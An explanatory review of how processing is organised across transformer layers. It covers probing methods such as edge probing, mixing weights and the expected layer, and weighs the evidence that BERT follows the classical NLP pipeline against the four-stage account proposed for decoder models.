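# Processing Stages Across the Layers of Language Models: The BERT Pipeline Claim and the Stages Described in Decoder Models

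## Transformer layers, the classical language pipeline and the two claims

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers that share a design but have different learned weights. The design doesn't assign a particular task to any layer, but researchers studying trained models have reported that processing follows a regular order from the first layer to the last. They have described two different orders. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) found that BERT, a model Google released in 2018, follows the steps of older language-processing software, from identifying parts of speech to matching pronouns with names. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed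 a sequence for GPT-style models that starts with joining word fragments and ends with adjusting the model's prediction.

### One sentence through the layers

Before a language model processes the sentence "Marguerite lost her keys in Toronto," a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "lost" usually has its own entry, but a rarer name may not, so "Marguerite" might be split into "Marg", "uer" and "ite". The model then looks up each token's vector in a table of learned vectors called the embedding matrix. Models like BERT and GPT-2 add a second vector that marks the token's position. At this point the vector for "her" contains no information about Marguerite and would be the same in any sentence with "her" in that position.

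What happens next is easiest to picture as a running total. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe a stream of vectors at each token position, which begins as the embedding and to which every component adds its output. This is the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions to it, one from an attention block and one from an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; the textbook's name is feedforward layer). If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ when it enters a layer, then

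$$r_i = x_i + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x_1), \text{LN}(x_2), \ldots)_i$$

$$h_i = r_i + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(r_i))$$

and $h_i$ is what the next layer receives. LN stands for layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. It keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. The equations show the arrangement common today, with normalization before each block and once more after the last layer. BERT has the older arrangement, in which normalization follows each addition.

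Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. A block contains several attention heads, 12 per layer in the original BERT, and each head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ and turns the results into weights,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

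where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors and softmax is a function that makes a set of scores positive and scales them to sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. A final matrix combines the outputs of all the heads and brings them back to the width of the stream. If a head gives the fragments of "Marguerite" a high weight at the position of "her", something about Marguerite ends up in the stream at "her".

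The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero (some models use a smoother function instead), and multiplies by a second matrix. The intermediate values are the block's neurons, and they usually outnumber the values in the stream. The first transformer had 2,048 neurons in each block and 512 values in the stream. Each neuron has its own row in the second matrix, so an active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. Some of the evidence about late layers depends on this, because a fixed vector has a fixed effect on the scores of particular words before later layers and normalization change it.

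After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, also called the unembedding, which is often just the embedding matrix transposed. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_m e^{u_m}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Marguerite lost her keys in" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Toronto", "Paris" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits changes them to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which keeps the ranking but puts more of the probability on "Toronto".

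Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures that confidence. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it falls from 1.20 bits to 0.64 when the logits double; three equally likely tokens would give 1.58. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only if the two are identical, and it depends on their order. Between the two distributions above, it is 0.17 bits in one direction and 0.23 in the other. Lad and colleagues use it to compare the output of an intact model with the output of the same model with a layer removed. Tenney and colleagues use it to measure how unevenly the information for a task is spread over the layers, by comparing a set of layer weights with a uniform one.

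### Encoder and decoder models

The attention formula does not specify which positions $j$ enter the sum. In a decoder model such as GPT-2 or Llama, the sum includes only the current position and earlier ones. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. An encoder model such as BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole text.

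This affects any comparison of encoders and decoders. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and a version that ends in "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first and the road in the second. An encoder's vector at "it" can reflect the difference, but a decoder's cannot at any layer, because the two texts are identical up to that word. A decoder can resolve the reference only at later tokens.

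The training tasks also differ. BERT's main task was to fill in blanks, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in *Masked Language Models*. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of those with a mask token and 10% with a random token, so "lunch was delicious" might become "lunch was gasp", and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model is trained to give a high probability to the original token at each picked position. BERT's second task was to judge whether two stretches of text were adjacent in the source. A decoder model's only task is to predict the next token at every position.

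So the last layers of the two kinds of model do different work. At the word "in", a decoder's final vector has to predict what follows, so the stream there must change from a representation of "in" into one that predicts "Toronto" or "Paris". BERT doesn't predict the next word, so its final vector at "in" has to recover at most "in" itself. A stage that sharpens a next-token prediction is therefore very unlikely to appear in BERT in the same form.

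The research is also uneven across models. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 studies, published up to October 2024, that looked for linguistic knowledge in models' internal vectors. BERT and its single-language variants appear in 122 of them, GPT-2 and its variants in 13, and Llama in none. Most of what is known about grammar layer by layer therefore comes from encoders, while the four-stage account comes from decoders. Differences between the two accounts could be due to the models or the methods.

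### The classical pipeline

Language-processing software once commonly analysed a sentence with a chain of programs, each using the annotations from earlier programs. The usual steps look like this for the example sentence.

| Step | What it determines | "Marguerite lost her keys in Toronto" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The grammatical class of each word | "lost" is a verb, "keys" a noun, "in" a preposition |
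| Constituents | Which words form phrases | "her keys" is a noun phrase, "in Toronto" a prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | Which word depends on which, and how | "Marguerite" is the subject of "lost", "keys" its object |
| Named entities | Which words name something, and of what type | "Marguerite" is a person, "Toronto" a place |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom, where and when | Marguerite is the loser, her keys the thing lost, Toronto the location |
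| Coreference | Which expressions refer to the same thing | "her" refers to Marguerite |

Constituents and dependencies are two ways of representing the syntax of a sentence, and parsing covers both. The order of the stages makes sense because it is hard to find the subject of a verb before knowing which word is the verb. But an error in one stage can cause errors in later ones. "In Toronto" could describe where she lost the keys or which keys she lost, and a program that assigns semantic roles from the wrong parse will get the roles wrong too.

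Even the textbook order varies somewhat. Tenney and colleagues list named entities after parsing, while Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) puts them in the same chapter as parts of speech, ahead of both kinds of parsing. The BERT study also includes two tasks that its headline order leaves out. Semantic proto-roles break a role down into properties, such as whether a participant acted on purpose. Relation classification identifies how two nouns in a sentence are connected, for example as cause and effect.

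Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, object more fundamentally to the classical pipeline as a standard of comparison, calling it naïve to suppose that the field ever had just one. Pioneers of machine translation discussed separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but they wanted each stage to leave as much ambiguity as possible unresolved and pass it on to the next. The stricter view came in the late 1970s and early 1980s, from a heavy reliance on formal logic and from psychological theories that split sentence processing into modules. Its proponents soon called it a convenient abstraction.

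Tenney and colleagues quote a line from a sports report, "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", which shows why the pioneers were careful about strict ordering. A strict pipeline has to decide what "toronto" names before it works out what happened to it, and would probably choose the city. Only the semantic role, as the thing that got smoked, makes it clear that this is a team. A system that follows the order loosely and revises its earlier decisions would be better at language than one that follows it rigidly, and arguably closer to the historical pipeline. Allowing for such revision makes the BERT claim harder to test, because it is less obvious what would count against it.

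### What a probe is

Both lines of research usually use a probe to tell what a vector contains. To test whether the sixth layer of BERT contains parts of speech, for example, a researcher runs sentences that linguists have labelled through the model and saves the vector at each word after layer six. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector alone, and scores it on sentences not used in training. The simplest classifier is a single matrix followed by a softmax. With 768 numbers in and 17 possible labels out, it has about 13,000 weights, compared with roughly 100 million in BERT. The language model stays frozen because training could otherwise change its vectors to suit the task.

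A good score shows that the classifier can recover the label from the vector. It is weaker evidence that the model had already worked out the label, because the classifier may have learned to do so itself. López-Otal and colleagues give the example of a syntax probe that learns to parse from the vectors instead of finding a parse already in them. Many researchers keep their probes small for this reason, though others argue for larger ones.

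### The two claims

The BERT claim is that, averaged over many sentences, the information a probe needs for part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference tends to become available in that order, from earlier to later layers. Tenney and colleagues measured this on the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

The decoder claim is that models of different families and sizes go through four overlapping stages at roughly similar relative depths (a layer's index divided by the number of layers): they combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, build more abstract features, turn those into a prediction of the next token, and finally adjust the output distribution. Lad and colleagues base this claim on five model families, with models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describes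 the whole scheme as "a hypothesis" and calls the last stage "residual calibration" instead of "residual sharpening".

The BERT claim is about where certain labels can be found, while the decoder claim is about what the layers do. The BERT studies measure how useful each layer is to a trained classifier. The decoder studies measure how far back attention reaches, how many neurons of a certain type each layer has, how uncertain a middle layer's predictions are when read through the output matrix, and how much removing a layer harms performance. None of these measurements directly identifies the stage at which a model performs a particular task.

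Averages can form a neat sequence even when every task is spread across most of the network, so the reported order may not be real. Niu and colleagues argue for similar reasons that the evidence for separate linguistic layers in BERT is inconclusive. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that individual sentences often depart from the average order, and Lad and colleagues note that several stages can occur within a single layer and that individual tokens may go through the stages differently.

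The last question is whether the model uses the information researchers find in it. A probe might recover from the stream at "her" that the word refers to Marguerite, even if no later layer uses that fact. Tenney and colleagues note that finding a pattern with their method "does not tell us how it is used". Removing a layer gives more direct evidence of use, since a change in the output shows that something in the layer mattered, but the change alone does not identify what mattered.

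## How a linguistic property is assigned to a layer

A 24-layer model produces 25 vectors for each token, counting the embedding as layer 0, and a probe can recover some linguistic labels from nearly all of them. A researcher who assigns parts of speech to one layer and coreference to a later one has to reduce the 25 probing results for each property to a single number. Several methods do this, and they can put the same property at quite different depths.

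### Edge probing

The tasks in the classical pipeline have different outputs. A tagger labels single words, a parser builds a tree, and a coreference program groups expressions from all over a document. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, broke all of them into small labelling decisions that one type of classifier can make. They called the format edge probing, because each decision corresponds to a labelled edge in a graph of the sentence. The classifier receives one or two spans of text and has to produce the label. The notation [i, j) means a span that starts at token i and stops just before token j. If each word of the earlier example sentence is one token and "Marguerite" is token 0, some of the decisions are:

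| Task | First span | Second span | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | [1, 2) "lost" | none | verb |
| Constituents | [2, 4) "her keys" | none | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | [0, 1) "Marguerite" | [1, 2) "lost" | subject |
| Semantic roles | [1, 2) "lost" | [2, 4) "her keys" | thing lost |
| Coreference | [0, 1) "Marguerite" | [2, 3) "her" | true |

The researcher supplies the spans, so the classifier doesn't have to identify "her keys" as a phrase. This makes the tasks easier than parsing, so the scores aren't comparable with a parser's.

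The classifier first uses a learned matrix to shrink each token's vector to 256 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of only the vectors inside each span, and a small two-layer network uses the results to give a separate probability for every possible label. When the classifier predicts whether "her" refers to Marguerite, it gets no vector for "lost" or "keys", so the language model must already have put any information the classifier uses from the rest of the sentence into the vectors for "her" and "Marguerite". The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier predicted).

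A one-point difference in F1 does not mean the same thing in every task. Tenney, Xia and colleagues trained the part-of-speech probe on about 2.1 million labelled words and the relation classification probe on fewer than 7,000 examples, and the number of possible labels ranged from two to 66 across tasks. Depth scores partly avoid this problem because they compare layers within each task before comparing tasks.

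Freezing the language model is especially important when the question is about layers, because training a probe on layer 3 could otherwise change the first three layers so that they do the task. Further training does move linguistic information between layers. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) trained three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they probed the models again, linguistic information was usually concentrated in earlier layers than before.

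### The best single layer

The simplest depth score is the layer with the highest result when a separate probe is trained on each layer. This score is useful for choosing a layer when only one can be used.

The layer with the highest accuracy is a less useful measure of where a property belongs, because many accuracy curves are nearly flat and the peak of such a curve is mostly noise. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that linear classifiers could recover English inflection, such as tense and number, with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 at every layer of the models they tested.

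The peak can also come long after the information first appears, because the residual stream carries it forward. In *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) therefore compared the best layer with the layer that has the largest gain over the previous one. They probed seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, and split part-of-speech tagging into words with their most frequent tag and words with a less usual one. The best layer was 3.6 on average for the usual tags and 6.1 for the unusual ones. The largest gains came in the opposite order, at layer 2.3 on average for the usual tags and 1.3 for the unusual ones. A layer can drop old information while adding new, which would hide a gain, so they repeated the test with probes that received each layer's vector joined to the previous layer's. The result was almost the same.

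### Mixing weights and the center of gravity

Tenney and colleagues used two other scores for BERT. For the first, one probe gets a weighted sum of all the layers instead of a single layer:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\gamma$ scales the whole sum. Training sets $\gamma$ and the numbers $a$ together with the rest of the probe. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and sum to one, and their average position is the center of gravity:

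$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

Suppose the weights for layers 0 to 4 of a four-layer model are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The center of gravity is 0.10 + 0.40 + 1.20 + 1.00 = 2.70, which is the average layer the probe draws on when all layers are available. Mixing the layers also extracts the information better than joining the top layer to the embedding. In the edge probing experiments of Tenney, Xia and colleagues, it raised F1 for BERT and GPT by one to three points on average.

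A layer's weight is a good guide to its importance only if the layers' vectors have similar lengths. If every vector in layer 4 of the example were halved, no information would be lost, and the probe could rebuild the same sum by doubling that layer's weight relative to the others. The weights would then be 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.40, and the center of gravity would rise from 2.70 to 2.96. Fayyaz and colleagues found this problem in XLNet, a model related to BERT whose embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its later layers. An earlier study had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings for coreference, but the large weight may only have compensated for their short length. BERT's layers have similar lengths, so the original results are less likely to be distorted in this way. Normalizing the vectors before mixing them corrects the problem.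 This is probably more necessary in modern decoder models, where nothing rescales the residual stream itself between layers.

Each layer's vector contains most of the information in the previous layer's vector, so a probe can often shift weight between neighbouring layers with little effect on its performance. The location of the information therefore doesn't fully determine the weights, even when the vectors have equal lengths.

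One center of gravity can also combine two different patterns when a task has two spans, because the probe may need different information from each. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) gave the verb and its argument separate mixing weights when they probed a multilingual BERT for semantic roles. The argument's weights mostly resembled those for dependency parsing. The verb's weights varied, even within this one model, with the scheme used to label the roles. With PropBank, a scheme close to syntax, the probe drew on the same layers for English verbs as for parsing. With VerbNet and FrameNet, which group verbs by meaning, it drew on lower layers that are also used to identify the word itself.

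De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, add that a center matches the peak only when the weights form a roughly normal curve. For example, if layers 0 to 4 have weights of 0.44, 0.05, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.44, the center is at layer 2, the layer with the smallest weight.

### Cumulative scores and the expected layer

The second score of Tenney and colleagues comes from a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mixture of layers 0 and 1, and so on until the last has every layer. If $S_\ell$ is the F1 of the probe that stops at layer $\ell$, the differential score is the gain from adding that layer, $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$. The expected layer is the average position of the gains:

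$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose the cumulative F1 scores in the four-layer model are 80, 88, 92, 94 and 95. The gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×8 + 2×4 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 15 = 1.73. This is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, averaged over the examples that need context and that the model eventually gets right. It is not exact because F1 is not an average over examples.

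The sum starts at layer 1 to exclude what can be predicted from the words alone, which is 80 points in the example. Counting those points as a gain at layer 0 would lower the expected layer to 0.27, and the result would mostly measure how easy the labels are to guess from a word list. The sum also excludes the five points that no layer supplies.

The same task has a depth of 1.73 by one score and 2.70 by the other. The scores can differ because a probe can label many examples from the first layer or two, while the layers most useful for the task as a whole may come later. Tenney and colleagues saw this pattern in BERT, where the highest mixing weights were often at or just after the last layers that still improved F1. The two scores also come from different data, since the mixing weights are learned from training examples and the gains are measured on held-out examples.

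Cumulative probes have an advantage over single-layer ones if a model discards information in its later layers. *Derivational Probing* (2025), for instance, applies the expected-layer measure to parts of a parse tree in BERT. It reports that accuracy levels off around the middle layers, whereas earlier work with single-layer probes had found a decline towards the top.

A cumulative score falls when an extra layer leads the probe to overfit its training data, although in principle this should never happen, because each new probe can give the added layer a weight near zero. Suppose the example scores are 80, 88, 92, 93 and 92. The gains are 8, 4, 1 and −1, and the expected layer is (8 + 8 + 3 − 4) / 12 = 1.25. The gains from the first two layers are the same as before, but the property now seems to arrive half a layer earlier.

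It is easier to see why if the formula is rearranged:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S_L - S_\ell}{S_L - S_0}$$

Each term is the share of the total gain still missing after layer $\ell$. The final score $S_L$ appears in every term, so an error in it affects the whole sum. In a 24-layer model with a total gain of 10 points and an expected layer of 5, a half-point drop in the final score moves the expected layer to 4. A 10-point gain is realistic, since Tenney, Xia and colleagues measured just under nine points for part-of-speech tagging in BERT-large. If the last score in the four-layer example fell to 81, the expected layer would be −29.

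Setting negative gains to zero, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did for one of their measures, prevents absurd values and gives 1.46 in the case above. But random rises still count without the random falls that would offset them, so a long flat stretch at the end of a noisy curve will raise the result.

### Late or spread out

Neither average shows how widely a property is spread. For that, Tenney and colleagues used the KL divergence from uniform, of the gains as well as the weights:

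$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell} s_\ell \log_2 (N s_\ell)$$

where $N$ is the number of layers in the sum. $K$ is zero when every layer counts equally and reaches $\log_2 N$ when one layer has everything. In the example it is 0.28 bits for the mixing weights, out of a possible 2.32. For the gains 8, 4, 2 and 1, divided by their total, it is 0.36 out of 2. The formula needs adjusting if any gain is negative, because the logarithm is then undefined. $K$ also takes no account of order, so shuffling the layers would not change it.

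Both numbers are necessary to make sense of a depth score. Here are four invented patterns of gains in a 24-layer model:

| Where the gain occurs | Expected layer | K (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in layers 1 to 6 | 3.5 | 2.00 |
| All in layer 12 | 12.0 | 4.58 |
| Equally in all 24 layers | 12.5 | 0.00 |
| Half in layer 1, half in layer 24 | 12.5 | 3.58 |

A property that improves by the same amount at each of 24 layers has an expected layer of (1 + 2 + … + 24) / 24 = 12.5. It appears to belong to a later stage than a property gained entirely in the first six layers, although a quarter of its improvement occurs in those same layers. Ranking tasks by expected layer can therefore amount to ranking them from concentrated to spread out. If syntax is concentrated in the early layers and meaning is spread across all of them, syntax will rank first even though no particular layer marks the start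 of work on meaning.

Mixing weights can be nearly uniform in practice. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) covers 247 tasks on two 12-layer models, and the lowest entropy of any set of weights was 3.62 bits, compared with 3.70 for a uniform set. When weights are this even, the center of gravity must be within about 1.3 layers of the midpoint of 6, whatever the task.

Some studies weight each layer by its raw probe accuracy, which pulls the average even more strongly towards the middle. With the F1 scores of 80, 88, 92, 94 and 95, the average layer is 2.08, while five identical scores would give 2. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used this measure on three decoder models and found a center close to half depth for every relation they tested. This is weak evidence for their interpretation that most of the signal is in the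 middle layers, because a probe that did equally well at every layer would have the same center, and their peak layers were unstable.

### What averaging layer numbers assumes

Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers because they consider the numbers ordinal data, which give an order but no distances. Averaging treats the step from layer 1 to layer 2 as equal to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. They call the expected layer a "layer torque" because it multiplies each layer's gain by the layer's distance from the bottom, as torque multiplies a force by the length of a lever.

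The assumption that layers are evenly spaced can decide which of two properties comes first. Suppose property A arrives entirely at layer 2 of a four-layer model, and property B arrives half at layer 1 and half at layer 4. Their expected layers are 2 and 2.5, so A comes first. Suppose also that layer 2 does much more processing than the others, and that a better scale of depth would keep the layers in the same order but place them at 1, 3, 3.5 and 4. A would then be at 3 and B still at 2.5, so B would come first.

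Averaging layer numbers is reasonable because each number counts the layers a vector has passed through, but twice the count doesn't necessarily mean twice the processing. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that it does, at least in decoder models. In interventions on several of them, layers in the second half did not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. A safer summary is the first layer by which half the total gain has been reached. In the worked example, this is layer 1 whatever distances are assigned between layers, though it still doesn't measure how spread out the gains are.

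### What a study should report

The most useful result to publish is the full curve for each task, from both single-layer and cumulative probes. De Vries and colleagues ran both on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and sometimes the single-layer score fell at a layer where the cumulative score rose. They suggest that the layer had lost some information to make room for more, an inference that requires both curves.

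Scores also need repeated runs with different random seeds, because late gains are often small. Tenney, Xia and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of half a point or less either way for most of their tasks, but about six points for BERT-large on a set of hard pronouns, where a one-point gain at a late layer means little. Repeated seeds only show how much the probe varies. Across the seven language models that Kunz and Kuhlmann tested with ten seeds each, the best layer for unusual tags still ranged from 4 to 11. Differences between the languages may explain some of that range, but it is large for models with 12 layers.

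A layer-0 baseline shows how much of the score needs no context, and a second baseline can show how much needs only neighbouring words. Tenney, Xia and colleagues let a probe on the word vectors of ELMo, an older recurrent model, also use one neighbouring word on each side. Averaged over tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between the word vectors alone and the full model. Much of what looks like sentence structure in a contextual vector may therefore be information about neighbouring words.

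Comparisons between models of different sizes should give layers as relative depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* provides some support for this, finding that layers at the same relative position matched best when a linear map connected a shallower model to a deeper one. The numbering convention has a small effect on relative depth. Because layers are counted from 1, a property spread evenly across them has an expected layer at 0.54 of the depth in a 12-layer model and 0.52 in a 24-layer one.

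Finally, a layer number does not fully specify which vector the probe received. A researcher can take the vector from the residual stream or from inside a block, and can use a word's last fragment or the average of all its fragments. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares three ways of extracting vectors from ten models and warns that the apparent location of a property may depend on which one is used. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 54,000 probing evaluations on recent Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It recommends reading the output of the second normalization step in a block about 60% of the way up the model, instead of the residual stream after the last layer.

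## The evidence that BERT follows the pipeline order

The claim that BERT follows the classical pipeline rests mainly on two studies from 2019. Both built on *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which reported that in other language models, of three different designs, parts of speech were easiest to recover from the lower layers and pronoun reference from layers near the top.

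### Before BERT

The three designs were a four-layer LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time), a six-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network, which builds each vector from a window of nearby words. Each model had two halves, one trained to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word. Each half saw only one side of the text, as a decoder does, but the researchers joined the two halves' vectors at every layer, so the probes got information from both sides.

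A linear classifier trained to tag parts of speech reached about 97% accuracy on all three models. It did best on the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Another linear classifier, trained to label phrases, reached an F1 near 80 at the best layers but only 18.1 with GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. In every model, phrase labelling worked best at the same layer as tagging or at a later one.

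Peters and colleagues tested coreference without training a classifier. They took 904 sentences that contained both a pronoun and the noun it referred to. They subtracted the average vector of the smallest phrase around each pronoun from the pronoun's vector, because words in the same phrase tend to have similar vectors whatever they refer to. They then picked the earlier noun that matched the pronoun in number and whose vector was most similar to the result. Accuracy peaked near the top of each model, at between 52% and 57%. Always choosing the first noun of the right number would have given 47%, and the best trained coreference system of the time reached 64%. With no trained probe, the accuracy can't come from a probe learning the task by itself, and in that respect this is better evidence than most of what came later for BERT.

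Peters and colleagues explained the order by the amount of context each task needs. Labelling a phrase requires more of the sentence than tagging a word, and the noun a pronoun refers to can be even further away. They also trained full systems for parsing, recognizing named entities and judging whether one sentence follows from another, each using a learned weighted mixture of all the layers. The layers with the largest weights were always below the top one, and they suggested that the top layers specialize in predicting words.

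### Eight tasks on BERT

Tenney and colleagues looked for the same progression in BERT, with more tasks and finer measurements. Their eight edge probing tasks were the six classical steps, semantic proto-roles and relation classification. The labels for five of them came from OntoNotes, a large collection of English texts that includes news and conversations. They froze the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, trained probes on each, and calculated a center of gravity and an expected layer for every task.

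The order they found was parts of speech, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Niu and colleagues later calculated that one of the two depth scores, the expected layer, follows this order closely, while the other, the center of gravity, follows it only weakly.

The scores also place the tasks in different parts of the network. In the 24-layer model, most of the improvement in F1 came in layers 1 to 7 for many of the tasks, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to labels that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. For example, "Marguerite" is likely to be a person in almost any sentence. But if most of the gains for most tasks fall in the same few layers, the differences in expected layer depend heavily on the smaller, later gains, and a task ranks late mainly because it keeps improving for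 longer.

The part-of-speech probe already got 89% of the tags right at layer 0, before attention had moved any information between words. The depth scores for tagging therefore describe only the minority of words whose class depends on the sentence, such as "lost" in "she lost" and "a lost key". They show that BERT resolves most of these words early, not that its first few layers do the tagging for the whole text.

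Syntactic information was fairly concentrated, but for semantic tasks such as relation classification and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform and scores kept rising through nearly all the layers. A "late" position for these tasks therefore mostly reflects information spread throughout the network. For named entities, the probe labeled many correctly after one layer and then improved slowly over the remaining layers. The slow improvement may involve finer distinctions, such as whether a place name stands for a city or an organization. Tenney and colleagues left open whether BERT has trouble representing the more semantic properties or whether such information is harder to localize in any model.

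The 12-layer model showed the same general order, at about the same relative depths. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because an accident of one training run would be unlikely to reappear in a second model of a different size. The matching relative depths also show that a layer number doesn't measure how many steps a task requires. If parsing needed, say, five layers of processing, both models should finish it around layer 5, but the deeper model spread the whole sequence over more layers.

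De Vries and colleagues found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one, although behavior across layers varied by part of speech. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports a similar organization in much newer language models.

### Two sentences, layer by layer

Tenney and colleagues also collected the predictions of the five OntoNotes probes for individual sentences at each layer. They picked out ambiguous cases because most labels are too easy to be interesting, and they listed the layers for two of these cases on their conference poster. The text is in lower case, which removes a clue human readers normally have.

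In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", the entity probe at first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3, the role probe had settled on "toronto" as the thing being smoked. The entity label then changed from place to organization, meaning the team, between layers 3 and 7. Named entities come before semantic roles in the classical order, so BERT resolved these two steps in reverse for this sentence.

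The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". It could mean that the country blacked out an interview today, or that a TV network called China Today did. The probes' predictions shifted from the first reading to the second. The part-of-speech label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organization in layers 4 to 5. The role prediction changed last, beginning to shift in layers 6 to 9 from the time of the event to the agent (whoever blacked out the interview). The labels changed in pipeline order this time, but it isn't obvious that the change was an improvement, since out of context the country seems at least as likely as the network.

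A strict pipeline would allow neither pattern, because each program's output is final. For BERT, then, "pipeline" describes where tasks fall on average, not a procedure the model follows on every input.

Tenney and colleagues describe the changes as BERT revising low-level decisions in the light of higher-level information. The probes can't establish this, because the role probe and the entity probe are separate classifiers, and one changing after the other doesn't mean that the first change caused the second. The words "playoffs" and "hits" could indicate that "toronto" is a team even if the network didn't represent who smoked whom. The entity probe's starting label is not very informative either, because at layer 0 the probe had no context and could only give the usual label for "toronto". The later change in label may therefore reflect only the addition of context, rather than the revision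 of an earlier decision.

### Surface, syntax and meaning

The other 2019 study used a coarser method. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran ten tests from SentEval, a toolkit in which a classifier has to predict one label for a whole sentence. For each sentence the classifier got a single vector, taken from the marker that BERT places at the start of its input. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the 12-layer model:

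| Test | Type | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which words occur | Surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | Syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | Syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Disturbed word order | Syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
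| Tense | Semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | Semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Randomly replaced noun or verb | Semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

In a summary that later papers often repeated, Jawahar and colleagues placed surface information at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The part about surface information fits the table well. On sentence length, for example, the classifier did 21 points worse at layer 12 than it did on a BERT with random weights. Training seems to make the upper layers drop simple facts about the input, and the researchers suggest that this makes room for more complex ones.

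The rest of the pipeline order fits less well. All three syntactic tests peak between layers 6 and 9, but so do four of the five semantic tests. The fifth, which uses randomly replaced words, peaks at the top. Niu and colleagues add that tense and number are arguably grammatical rather than semantic.

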